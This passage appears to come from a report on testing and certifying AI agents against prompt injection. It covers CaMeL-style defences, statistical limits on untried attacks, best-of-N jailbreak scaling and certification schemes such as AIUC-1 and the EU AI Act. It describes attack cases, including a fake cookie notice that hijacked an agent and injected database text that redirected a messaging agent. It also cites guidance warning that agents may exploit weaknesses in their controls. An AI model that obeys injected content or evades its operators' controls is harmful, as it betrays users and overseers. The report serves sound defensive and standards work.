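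The design prevents attackers from adding actions, but false content on the screen can still make the agent take the wrong branch. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it, which opened the attacker's website. Extra checks by other models did not reliably stop such attacks. Policies help little here because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning that software could check.

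Guarantees can also fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one CaMeL agent read a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The coordinator included text from the database in an instruction to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole instruction. An attack in the database could therefore change the messaging agent's plan.

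The researchers prove that this weakness is general. In any such team where one agent can read untrusted data and include it in an instruction to another, that data can shape the second agent's plan for at least one user request. This does not contradict Villa and colleagues' theorem, which covers a proposer and a checker working on the same request, not agents that give each other instructions.

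Peters-Gill and colleagues fix the problem by sending instructions and data separately, with an interpreter that keeps untrusted data out of the instructions. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and never with the fix. The proof is better evidence than these rates, because the attacks were chosen in advance and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection. On AssetOpsBench, the fix lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

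### What a certificate could cover

A standard based on these designs would certify a list of excluded consequences instead of an attack success rate. This is a form of limited immunity. For an email agent, the list might include:

- Sending an email to an address taken from untrusted text.
- Sending a document to someone who does not have permission to read it.
- Using a tool because an incoming email asked for it.

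The certificate would need to list the conditions for each exclusion: who assigns the labels, which policies apply and whether the user can override them. An auditor would examine the software that enforces the policies and could test it as Zverev and colleagues did, by letting an attacker control the model's output. The certificate should also give the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes and the number of approvals it requests.

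The model's own resistance to attack would need a separate score, because it still matters for everything the list leaves out, such as misleading summaries and bad recommendations, and for actions that a careless user might approve. A developer could then replace the model without losing the exclusions, as long as the policies, labels and enforcing software stayed the same. Resistance and the share of completed tasks would have to be measured again.

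## Estimating the risk from attacks nobody has tried

Testers can measure how often a model resists the attacks they try, but a standard also has to account for attacks that nobody has tried. Several published methods use test results to estimate the risk from untried attacks, and each relies on an assumption about how future attacks will resemble past ones.

### What a clean test proves

An agent that fails with probability p on each attempt has a (1 − p)^n chance of surviving n independent attempts. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

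(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This shortcut, the rule of three, gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. For the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 with auto mode succeeded, the limit is 2.3%. The true rate may be zero, but an agent that failed in 1% of such scenarios would still have a 27% chance of passing all 129.

To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials with no successful attacks. To claim a rate below 1 in a million, they need 3 million. Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1 had roughly 7,100 runs, less than a quarter of the smaller requirement, and at least one attack succeeded. The table applies the rule to published results with no successful attacks.

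| Clean result | Trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 with auto mode, browser scenarios | 110 | 2.7% |
| Opus 5 with auto mode, browser scenarios | 129 | 2.3% |
| Coding requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself | 369 | 0.8% |
| CaMeL on AgentDojo | 629 | 0.5% |
| Public emails to Irarrázaval's agent | 6,000 | 0.05% |

These limits are probably too low in some rows because the trials were not fully independent. The 6,000 emails came from about 2,000 people, and someone whose first email failed may have sent several similar ones. If each person counts as one trial, the rule gives a limit of 0.15% of people instead of 0.05% of emails. AgentDojo's 629 cases are also not fully independent, because they reuse the same 97 user tasks.

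The browser test has the same problem. Attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to count scenarios than attempts. Each scenario allowed 10 attempts, and a developer who counted every attempt could describe the Opus 5 result as 1,290 trials without a successful attack and claim a limit of 0.23%.

The rule also assumes that testers detect every successful attack. If the program that scores the runs misses half of them, a test with no detected successes is consistent with a failure rate twice as high as the rule gives.

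### Attacks from the same source

Even with independent trials, the limit holds only for attacks that come from the same source as those in the test.

Suppose an agent always falls for one attack family, and this family makes up 1 in 1,000 of the attacks in the test. The agent has an 88% chance of passing 129 trials without a failure. The 2.3% limit is correct for the testers' mixture of attacks, but an attacker who uses only that family will succeed every time.

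Similarly, Fable 5.1's limit of 2.7% applies to further attacks written for Claude Opus 4.7, the testers' original target, but not to attacks that someone writes after studying Fable 5.1.

Running an automated attacker for longer may help less than the number of trials suggests. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three runs of an attacker that learned from its results. By the twelfth round, its attempts at each goal were 37% to 39% less varied than at the start, though they succeeded more often. The decline was smaller after adjusting for the attacks' length. Later attempts by such an attacker resemble one another, so counting each as an independent trial would make the limit look lower than it is.

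### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, a single copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait about 114 years to see one failure.

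Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli looked at a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its developers removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, the developers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no earlier knowledge of a program should conclude from a period without failures. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and its failure rate is constant, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

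t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To be confident about a much longer period, an evaluator needs strong evidence from outside the test.

A developer's good record is weaker evidence that its next product will succeed than one might expect. If a development method has produced n successful products and no failures, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no earlier knowledge. After nine successes, that chance is 91%. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, which is hard to judge for software.

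Proofs can supply stronger evidence, but they apply to a formal description of the product, which may not match the product. The guarantees for CaMeL and FIDES have the same limitation.

Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns from repeated testing and repair. In one command and control system, the average time between failures grew 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew 11.7-fold. Common faults appear early, so the remaining ones take longer to find and fixing each one helps less.

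A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only further testing can show that it did not. This happens with agents too. For example, a cybersecurity filter made Fable 5.1 easier to hijack.

An email agent does not need the reliability of a flight computer, and testers can run many copies of it at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very high reliability for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible. They added that the main doubt is then whether the test itself can be trusted, including the software that runs it and judges the results. Anthropic's mislabelled "without thinking" runs are an example of an error in a test of agents.

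They also denied that their work had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that evaluators can collect about it. They mainly criticized standards that require an extremely low failure rate, acknowledged to be impossible to demonstrate, and then allow products to be certified by a weaker method. A zero-failure standard for agents could easily have the same flaw if completing a test without failures were enough to meet it.

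The aircraft analysis is, if anything, too optimistic for agents. It assumes that test inputs are statistically similar to those in use. Unlike the pilots and weather that affect a flight computer, attackers search for inputs that make an agent fail.

### Forecasting rare failures from the extremes of a sample

The rule of three treats every failed attack alike, although some come much closer to working than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for these differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. A query that fails on one try may still work once in a thousand tries.

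The method uses only the most dangerous queries in the sample:

1. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, for example by sampling many answers to it.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use and convert the score back into a probability.

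Suppose the top 1% of queries in a test each work at least 0.1% of the time, and the top 0.1% work at least 1% of the time. Extending a line through these two points gives a prediction that the top 0.01% will work at least 4.6% of the time, and the top 0.001% at least 13%. A test of 1,000 queries might therefore contain no query that works much more than 1% of the time, while 100,000 queries would probably include one that works about 13% of the time.

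The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The share was 72% across a wider range of sample sizes. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

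A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a pass mark. If the forecast is 1%, the true figure could easily be 0.1% or 10%. The forecasts are still useful as an early warning of a likely problem, before any attack has clearly succeeded. Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance that at least one of n queries succeeds when each gets a single answer. This chance can be high even if each query rarely succeeds, because many small probabilities add up.

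The forecast depends on just ten queries, so a different sample can change it noticeably. A sample may also be too small to show how the most extreme queries behave. Above all, the method assumes that queries in real use follow the same distribution as test queries. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who do not adapt, but they note that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

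They forecast how often models would give dangerous instructions and how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. They did not apply the method to agent hijacking.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

Other methods fit a curve to the attack success rate as attempts increase. Researchers want these curves to match measured results more closely than the k-attempt formula does when it starts from a single average rate.

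Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made small random changes to 159 harmful requests and tried each request up to 10,000 times. They fitted this formula to the share of requests that had succeeded after N attempts:

−log(success rate) = aN^(−b)

Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single attempt with the unaltered requests succeeded 0.6% of the time. With altered requests, the success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. A curve through the last two points has b ≈ 0.28 and predicts about 88% after 100,000 attempts.

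Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the result of up to 10,000. The average error was 4.6 percentage points across text, image and audio attacks. But the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that attackers eventually broke most often, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each harmful request its own probability of success. They assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. Testers try each request n times, estimate the shape of the curve and then predict the result of N attempts:

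success rate after N = 1 − (1 − success rate after n) × (n/N)^α

The number α describes how quickly the remaining requests succeed as attempts increase. When α is small, many requests almost never succeed, so extra attempts add few successes. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000 when α is 0.4, but only 68% when α is 0.1.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that which of two attacks has the higher success rate can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text had a lower success rate than another attack on the first attempt, but a higher one by the fifteenth. A standard that compares only single attempts could therefore rank the wrong attack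 as more dangerous.

The fitted curve describes one combination of attacker, model, judge and set of requests. Feng and colleagues warn that changing the requests may change the whole forecast, so a developer could not reuse a curve fitted to harmful chat requests for a different set of tasks.

Researchers also disagree about the curve's shape. In Feng and colleagues' formula, α stays the same regardless of the number of attempts. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the corresponding exponent slowly rises with more attempts, so the share of requests that resist every attempt falls faster than the formula predicts. If so, forecasts from a few attempts will tend to understate how often a very persistent attacker succeeds. Hughes and colleagues' low forecasts for the weakest models are consistent with this, though they could have other causes.

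Biroli's alternative uses ideas from the physics of particles crossing energy barriers. It assigns each request a basic level of safety and each random variation its own barrier, and it describes a model's resistance with five numbers. With data from up to 100 variations per request, it predicted the results for 10,000 variations. The tests used small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds for the strongest current models.

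All three studies deal with attempts that do not build on earlier ones, and Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that improve step by step. This is a serious restriction, given how much GPT-Red gained from revising its attacks. The studies also tested jailbreaks of models, not the hijacking of agents.

### Estimating undiscovered types from those seen once

The methods described so far estimate how often attacks succeed, but a tester may also want to know how many types of failure are still undiscovered. Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a rainforest. If they have seen many species only once, there are probably many more they have not seen.

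Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this reasoning to fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each "species" is a path that an input takes through the program's code, together with whether the program crashes. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will reveal a new species is:

U ≈ f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of inputs tried. After 12 hours of testing an image library, Böhme's fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and seen 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, with 95 such paths in 124.8 million inputs, it was 0.8 in a million.

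No input had crashed the program, so any crash would have been a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate is therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause a crash. The actual chance may be much lower, because most new paths are harmless.

Testers may still have many species left to find even when the chance of discovering a new one is low. Another formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of species by adding about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the estimated total was about 6,370. By this estimate, more than a fifth of the paths were still missing, but each was so rare that the fuzzer would seldom reach it.

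Using the Good-Turing estimate to decide when to stop testing is more reliable than stopping after a period with no new discoveries. In Böhme's test, an estimate based on the time since the last discovery sometimes changed by a factor of 10,000 within seconds, whereas the Good-Turing estimate changed smoothly.

The estimate still needs a large sample to be precise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a published bound on its error for independent samples. Under this bound, the true chance of seeing something new is, with 95% confidence, within about 16 percentage points of the estimate after 1,000 samples and within about 1.6 points after 100,000. The actual error may be smaller.

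The result also depends on how finely testers divide the types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) used related estimates to find gaps in the data for systems that recognise physical activities from wearable sensors. Subdividing the activities by sensor angle and movement intensity raised the number of types in one dataset from 14 to 78, and also raised the estimated share of poorly covered situations. With an even finer division, about 95% of real use fell into types with fewer than five examples. Attack families have no agreed boundaries, so an estimate of undiscovered families could change just as much even if the agent stayed the same.

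Böhme's estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If it can never produce a kind of file, running it for longer won't show how the program handles such files. Fuzzers also learn during a test, which can make forecasts inaccurate. Ten minutes into one test, Böhme's method predicted that the share of the program's code covered would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%.

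Neither Böhme nor Pal and colleagues applied these estimates to attacks on agents.

### The time and money needed to find a break

A standard could measure the effort needed to find a new attack instead of estimating how many remain undiscovered. Researchers can record the attempts, hours of expert work, computing expense or reward it took to produce a successful attack. The higher the figure, the fewer attackers will find the agent worth attacking.

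Public competitions provide some of this information. In the March 2026 competition, contestants made about 200 attempts for each success against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI notes that resistance did not always rise with capability, so a buyer cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to break.

An average number of attempts does not show how early the successes come. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures this for agents that use tools. Testers try a series of attack strategies on each task and record which one first makes the agent comply with a harmful request. They then plot two curves:

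- The discovery curve shows the share of tasks in which a strategy has worked by each point in the series.
- The survival curve shows the share in which the agent has resisted every strategy so far.

The area under the discovery curve summarises the result in one number. Suppose attackers try ten strategies on two agents and break each agent in half of the tasks. If one agent fails at the first strategy and the other only at the tenth, the attackers' final success rate is the same for both, but the first agent's area is much larger. *Helpful to a Fault* applies this method to agents, but its attacker is the user, not a third party who hides instructions in a document.

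Expressing results in money makes them easier to compare with what an attacker stands to gain. Hughes and colleagues reported that making 100 attempts per request against GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. Few attackers would find that expensive, but the figure covers only the computing cost of running a ready-made attack, not the work of inventing it.

A bounty, a reward for finding a break, would measure more directly how much money it takes to get one found. If someone claims a $10,000 bounty, at least one person was willing to find a break for that sum. An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret. The agent may be very robust, or skilled attackers may have ignored the offer or found a break that was worth more to a criminal. Irarrázaval's challenge has the same ambiguity, because it doesn't show what a well-paid specialist could have done.

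Prices can also fall quickly once attackers have a tool like GPT-Red. A certificate that gives a price to break should therefore include the date, the attackers' skills and the tools they used.

### What each method can bound

Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a one-time assessment cannot bound what an attacker does after the assessment ends. The table shows what can be inferred from each method about three kinds of untried attack, given that method's assumptions. Only the rule of three gives a confidence limit on the attack success rate, while the other methods give forecasts, estimates or measures of effort.

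| Method | More of the same attacks | New variants of a known family | New families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Upper limit on the success rate | Only if the test sampled such variants at random | No |
| Forecasting from extremes | Forecast of the most dangerous query, often within a factor of ten | Only variants from the same source | No |
| Repeated-attempt curves | Forecast of the success rate after more attempts | Only variants from the same random process | No |
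| Good-Turing | Chance that the next attempt reveals a new type | Yes, if each variant counts as a type and the same search can produce it | Only families that the same search can produce |
| Time or price to break | Effort that particular attackers needed | Effort only, if those attackers tried new variants | No, although attackers may discover some |

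## What current laws, standards and certificates require

Current laws, standards and certificates mostly require companies to follow and document a security process. None of the main schemes requires a robustness guarantee, and none appears to set a maximum attack success rate. AIUC-1, a private certificate for AI agents that requires regular adversarial testing, is the closest to a standard for resistance to known attacks.

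The table applies the five parts of a standard to AIUC-1, to Article 15 of the EU's AI Act and the draft standard that supports it, and to guidance that US agencies published in October 2026.

| Part | AIUC-1 | Article 15 and draft prEN 18282 | US guidance on incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | A named agent, within a scope the vendor chooses | The whole high-risk AI system | Highly capable agents, mainly during training and evaluation |
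| Threat model | Attacks such as prompt injection and jailbreaks | Outsiders who exploit the system's weaknesses | The agent's own uninstructed actions |
| Definition of failure | A failed test in any of several risk categories | A change in the system's use, outputs or performance | A significant action that breaks the operator's controls |
| Pass rule | An audit of controls plus tests, with no known limit on attack success | An "appropriate" level of cybersecurity | None |
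| Period of validity | 12 months, with tests at least every 3 months | The system's whole life | Not applicable |

### AIUC-1, a private certificate for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, safety and data privacy, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. In August 2026, Lovable became the first coding agent platform to earn it, as Stan (2026) reported in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*.

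AIUC described its process in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* and accounts from the auditor Sensiba and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, together give these steps:

1. The vendor and an auditor define which agent they are assessing.
2. The auditor works with the vendor to gather evidence and identify gaps in its controls, and AIUC tests the agent.
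3. The vendor fixes the weaknesses that the tests reveal.
4. The auditor, whom AIUC has accredited, assesses the controls and sends a report to AIUC.
5. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

The whole process takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's guide.

Under requirement B001, the vendor must implement an adversarial testing programme, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. An unofficial summary, aiuc1.pages.dev's *Security*, describes quarterly third-party tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from).

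A separate requirement covers the agent's tools. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The vendor provides evidence that the agent can use only approved tools and that the software limits the number or value of transactions and records every tool call. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its role.

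These controls come close to limited immunity, because a cap on refunds still applies when an attacker has fooled the model. But the auditor relies on configuration records and test results, which do not prove that the agent can never exceed the cap. Some protections, such as human approval for sensitive tools, are also optional, so two certified agents may be protected quite differently.

The tests produce pass and fail rates for each risk category, according to ElevenLabs, a certified voice AI company. However, AIUC-1 does not appear to specify a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of simulated attacks.

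Without the number of attacks, a buyer can't use the rule of three to judge how much a clean result proves.

Letting vendors fix weaknesses before certification makes agents safer, but it makes the final result harder to interpret, because a retest with the same attacks would not show whether the fix works against other attacks.

AIUC leaves the final decision to the buyer. In the refund example, the report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, the fixes and the remaining risk, and the bank decides whether it can accept that risk. AIUC also says that certification does not guarantee safety and that a test of the model alone cannot show whether a particular deployment has suitable controls.

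The certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor must have the agent tested at least every 3 months to keep it. That is frequent for a certificate, but a vendor could still switch to a new model between tests. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and to check which model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered.

### Conflicts of interest in AIUC-1

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them.

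The vendor also chooses its auditor. Auditors compete for repeat business, so they have a reason to be lenient. Zeltser notes that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used audit of how service companies protect their customers' data. AIUC-1 has no outside authority comparable to the professional accounting body that runs SOC 2 or the accredited certification bodies that issue certificates for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

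Another criticism, from Zeltser, is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products count as agents and which to certify. A vendor could certify an agent that only answers customers' questions but leave out a version that issues refunds. A buyer who saw the certificate on the vendor's website might assume that it covered both.

AIUC has since proposed definitions to the Financial Stability Board, including one of an "agentic system" that covers the models, prompts, memory, tools, permissions and human oversight. If every AIUC-1 certificate had to include all of these, a vendor could no longer leave a risky tool out of the certificate's scope, but it could still choose which product to submit.

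AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money directly from losses on certified agents. This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with credit rating agencies, which did not insure investors against bad ratings, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear. Stan reported that certification comes with underwriting from Lloyd's, the London insurance market. If insurers at Lloyd's bear most of the losses, AIUC mainly risks its future business with them.

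Insurance also gives AIUC no reason to prevent harm that never leads to a claim. If a hijacked agent leaks confidential files and nobody notices, neither AIUC nor Lloyd's pays anything.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest and advises financial institutions not to let certificates replace their own judgement. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". This warning applies to AIUC-1 too, because if AIUC's tests miss an attack, every certified agent with the same weakness may be exposed at once.

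### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, including those companies use to screen job applicants. So it would probably cover an agent that scores CVs, but not one that only sorts a person's email.

The EU AI Act uses "robustness" mainly for resilience to errors and faults, and covers attacks under "cybersecurity". Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. This wording fits indirect prompt injection well, because the attacker is usually a third party.

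The protective measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they have to address five problems:

- Data poisoning: an attacker manipulates the training data.
- Model poisoning: an attacker manipulates a ready-made component that developers use in training.
- Adversarial examples: an attacker designs an input to make the model err.
- Confidentiality attacks: an attacker extracts private information from the system.
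- Model flaws: an attacker exploits a defect in the model.

The article requires the system to reach an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its life. It sets no limit on successful attacks and requires no mathematical guarantee, so two providers could reasonably disagree about whether a 1% attack success rate is appropriate for the same agent. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

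The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the supporting standards were late. Under the proposal, the duties would apply to systems such as CV screening by December 2027 at the latest. Providers therefore need to check which date now applies to their systems.

### The draft European standard prEN 18282

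A technical standard can define a word such as "appropriate" with criteria a provider can check. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are preparing prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5). If they adopt it and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, systems that follow the standard will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still appears to be a draft. It carries a warning that it may change and is not yet a European Standard. The public comment period ran until July 15, 2026, according to the German standards body's catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

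Under the draft, a provider works through a documented process:

1. Describe how and where the system operates, and what needs protection.
2. Identify the system's vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them.
3. Decide which of the resulting risks are relevant.
4. Choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks.
5. Test the system and document the results.

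The clause on testing has separate parts for identifying the relevant attacks, designing the tests and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. These three parts fit on one page, and the part on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page. That leaves room for general instructions but hardly for a catalogue of attacks or a table of limits for different products, so the provider will probably have to choose and justify the attacks, the attacker's assumed knowledge and the pass mark.

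This approach makes sense for a standard that covers everything from CV screening to medical devices, because no single catalogue or limit would suit them all. But it lets a provider choose a weak attacker and a generous limit, so how well the standard works will depend on who reviews the justification.

The Act lets providers assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses it lists. Outside bodies mainly assess biometric systems and products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. A regulator may still inspect the provider's documents later.

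The draft covers agents in less detail than older kinds of AI. CEN and CENELEC define both direct and indirect prompt injection, but they devote about eleven pages of measures to the five problems in Article 15 and only about one to threats specific to generative AI. They also define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which fits an altered photograph better than an email written entirely by an attacker.

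CEN and CENELEC state that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that their draft standard doesn't guarantee protection against every possible attack. When a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is useful while defences are immature, but it means two compliant systems may differ greatly in how well they resist attacks.

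The draft also excludes conventional cybersecurity, such as the protection of servers and networks. An agent's safety can depend heavily on ordinary software that limits its access, and a reviewer would have to consult other standards to assess that software.

### ETSI EN 304 223 and other process requirements

ETSI, another European standards organisation, has already published EN 304 223, a standard for the cybersecurity of AI models and systems. It covers organisations that develop, deploy or operate AI systems, but not models built purely for academic research, according to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*. ETSI aligned it closely with a voluntary code of practice that the UK government finalised in January 2025.

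The standard arranges its requirements by stage, from design and development to deployment, maintenance and end of life. Many use the word "shall", which makes them conditions for claiming to follow the standard. Using the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

HackerOne, a company that runs security testing programmes, considers vulnerability management and security testing central to EN 304 223. A company that followed the standard for an agent would show that it manages security throughout the product's life. This is useful because many failures come from untested changes, but a buyer would still not know how often attacks succeed.

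A draft requirement from HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, mentions randomized smoothing, which can provide a robustness guarantee, but does not require such a guarantee. A company must evaluate whether its models need further protection, such as adversarial training or randomized smoothing, and adopt any measures it considers necessary. It must document the evaluation, repeat it at least every six months and revisit it after a security incident.

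A company could meet HITRUST's requirement by recording a well-argued decision not to use randomized smoothing. If the company does use the method, the requirement sets no minimum radius for the guarantee.

Some standards bodies are considering more specific tests. A proposal listed by BSI, the British standards body, would grade attackers of deep learning systems into four levels, much as smart card laboratories grade attacks by difficulty.

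### The US AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research into agent security and identity. NIST promised to publish guidelines in the following months and began by asking companies and researchers for comments.

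The guidelines will be voluntary. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) also describes plans for security evaluations that would help consumers compare products. These evaluations could eventually provide the shared catalogue and scores that buyers need, but the Initiative does not yet seem to have produced a pass mark for robustness.

NIST has made more visible progress on identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on how organisations can identify agents and control what they are allowed to do. A company that gives each agent its own identity can restrict that agent's permissions and trace its actions. This can limit the damage from a hijacking, but it does not make the model more resistant to attack. NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on agents gives testers common terms but does not set a pass mark.

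In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for a different danger, incidents in which agents act without authorisation. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described them as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments in which developers test models.

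NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence agents", but its definition would also fit many ordinary AI agents. CAISI contributed to the guidance under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's controls. They count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. An agent that decides by itself to break into another company's server therefore causes a control incident, but if a malicious web page tells it to do so, the injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

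Even so, several of the practices would also limit the harm from hijacking:

- Give agents access only to the information, systems and tools they need.
- Restrict network access to an approved list where possible, and monitor the connection.
- Build ways to block or stop an agent quickly.
- Strengthen containment before restarting an agent after an incident.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. They also recommend having both people and AI systems try to defeat those controls before companies use them. Nasr and colleagues recommended similar tests for defences against prompt injection. But the agencies do not specify a number of attempts or an acceptable failure rate, so their guidance cannot serve as a pass-fail standard for agents.

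### Numerical limits, adaptive attackers and withdrawal

No scheme discussed here appears to set a numerical limit on successful attacks. A single limit for all agents would be hard to justify, because some can do far more harm than others. A scheme could instead require each vendor to publish the attack success rate for its agent, the number of attempts and the attacker's level of access.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. A buyer may receive a measured result even though the law sets no threshold for it. But if providers choose their own tests, the results may be no easier to compare than the scores that Anthropic and OpenAI publish from their private tests.

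The schemes allow for adaptive attackers but leave many details open. The contents of prEN 18282 include red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers, and the US agencies want both people and AI systems to test controls. AIUC-1 requires repeated adversarial tests. None of them appears to set minimum resources for the attacker or to require that the developer has not trained the system on the attacks. A vendor might therefore comply by using a weak attacker that makes only a few attempts.

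No scheme appears to withdraw a certificate automatically when someone discovers a new attack. Under AIUC-1, an attack that appeared just after a quarterly test could go untested for up to three months. AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess an agent after a change in the threat environment, a serious incident or a change to its model, prompts, tools or permissions. This is advice to the institutions, not a rule for cancelling AIUC's own certificates.

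Under Article 44 of the AI Act, a certificate that an outside body issues for a high-risk system can last much longer, up to four or five years depending on the type of system. The body can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the problem in time. A new attack could therefore lead to withdrawal, but only after the body learned of it and judged the system's protection no longer appropriate.

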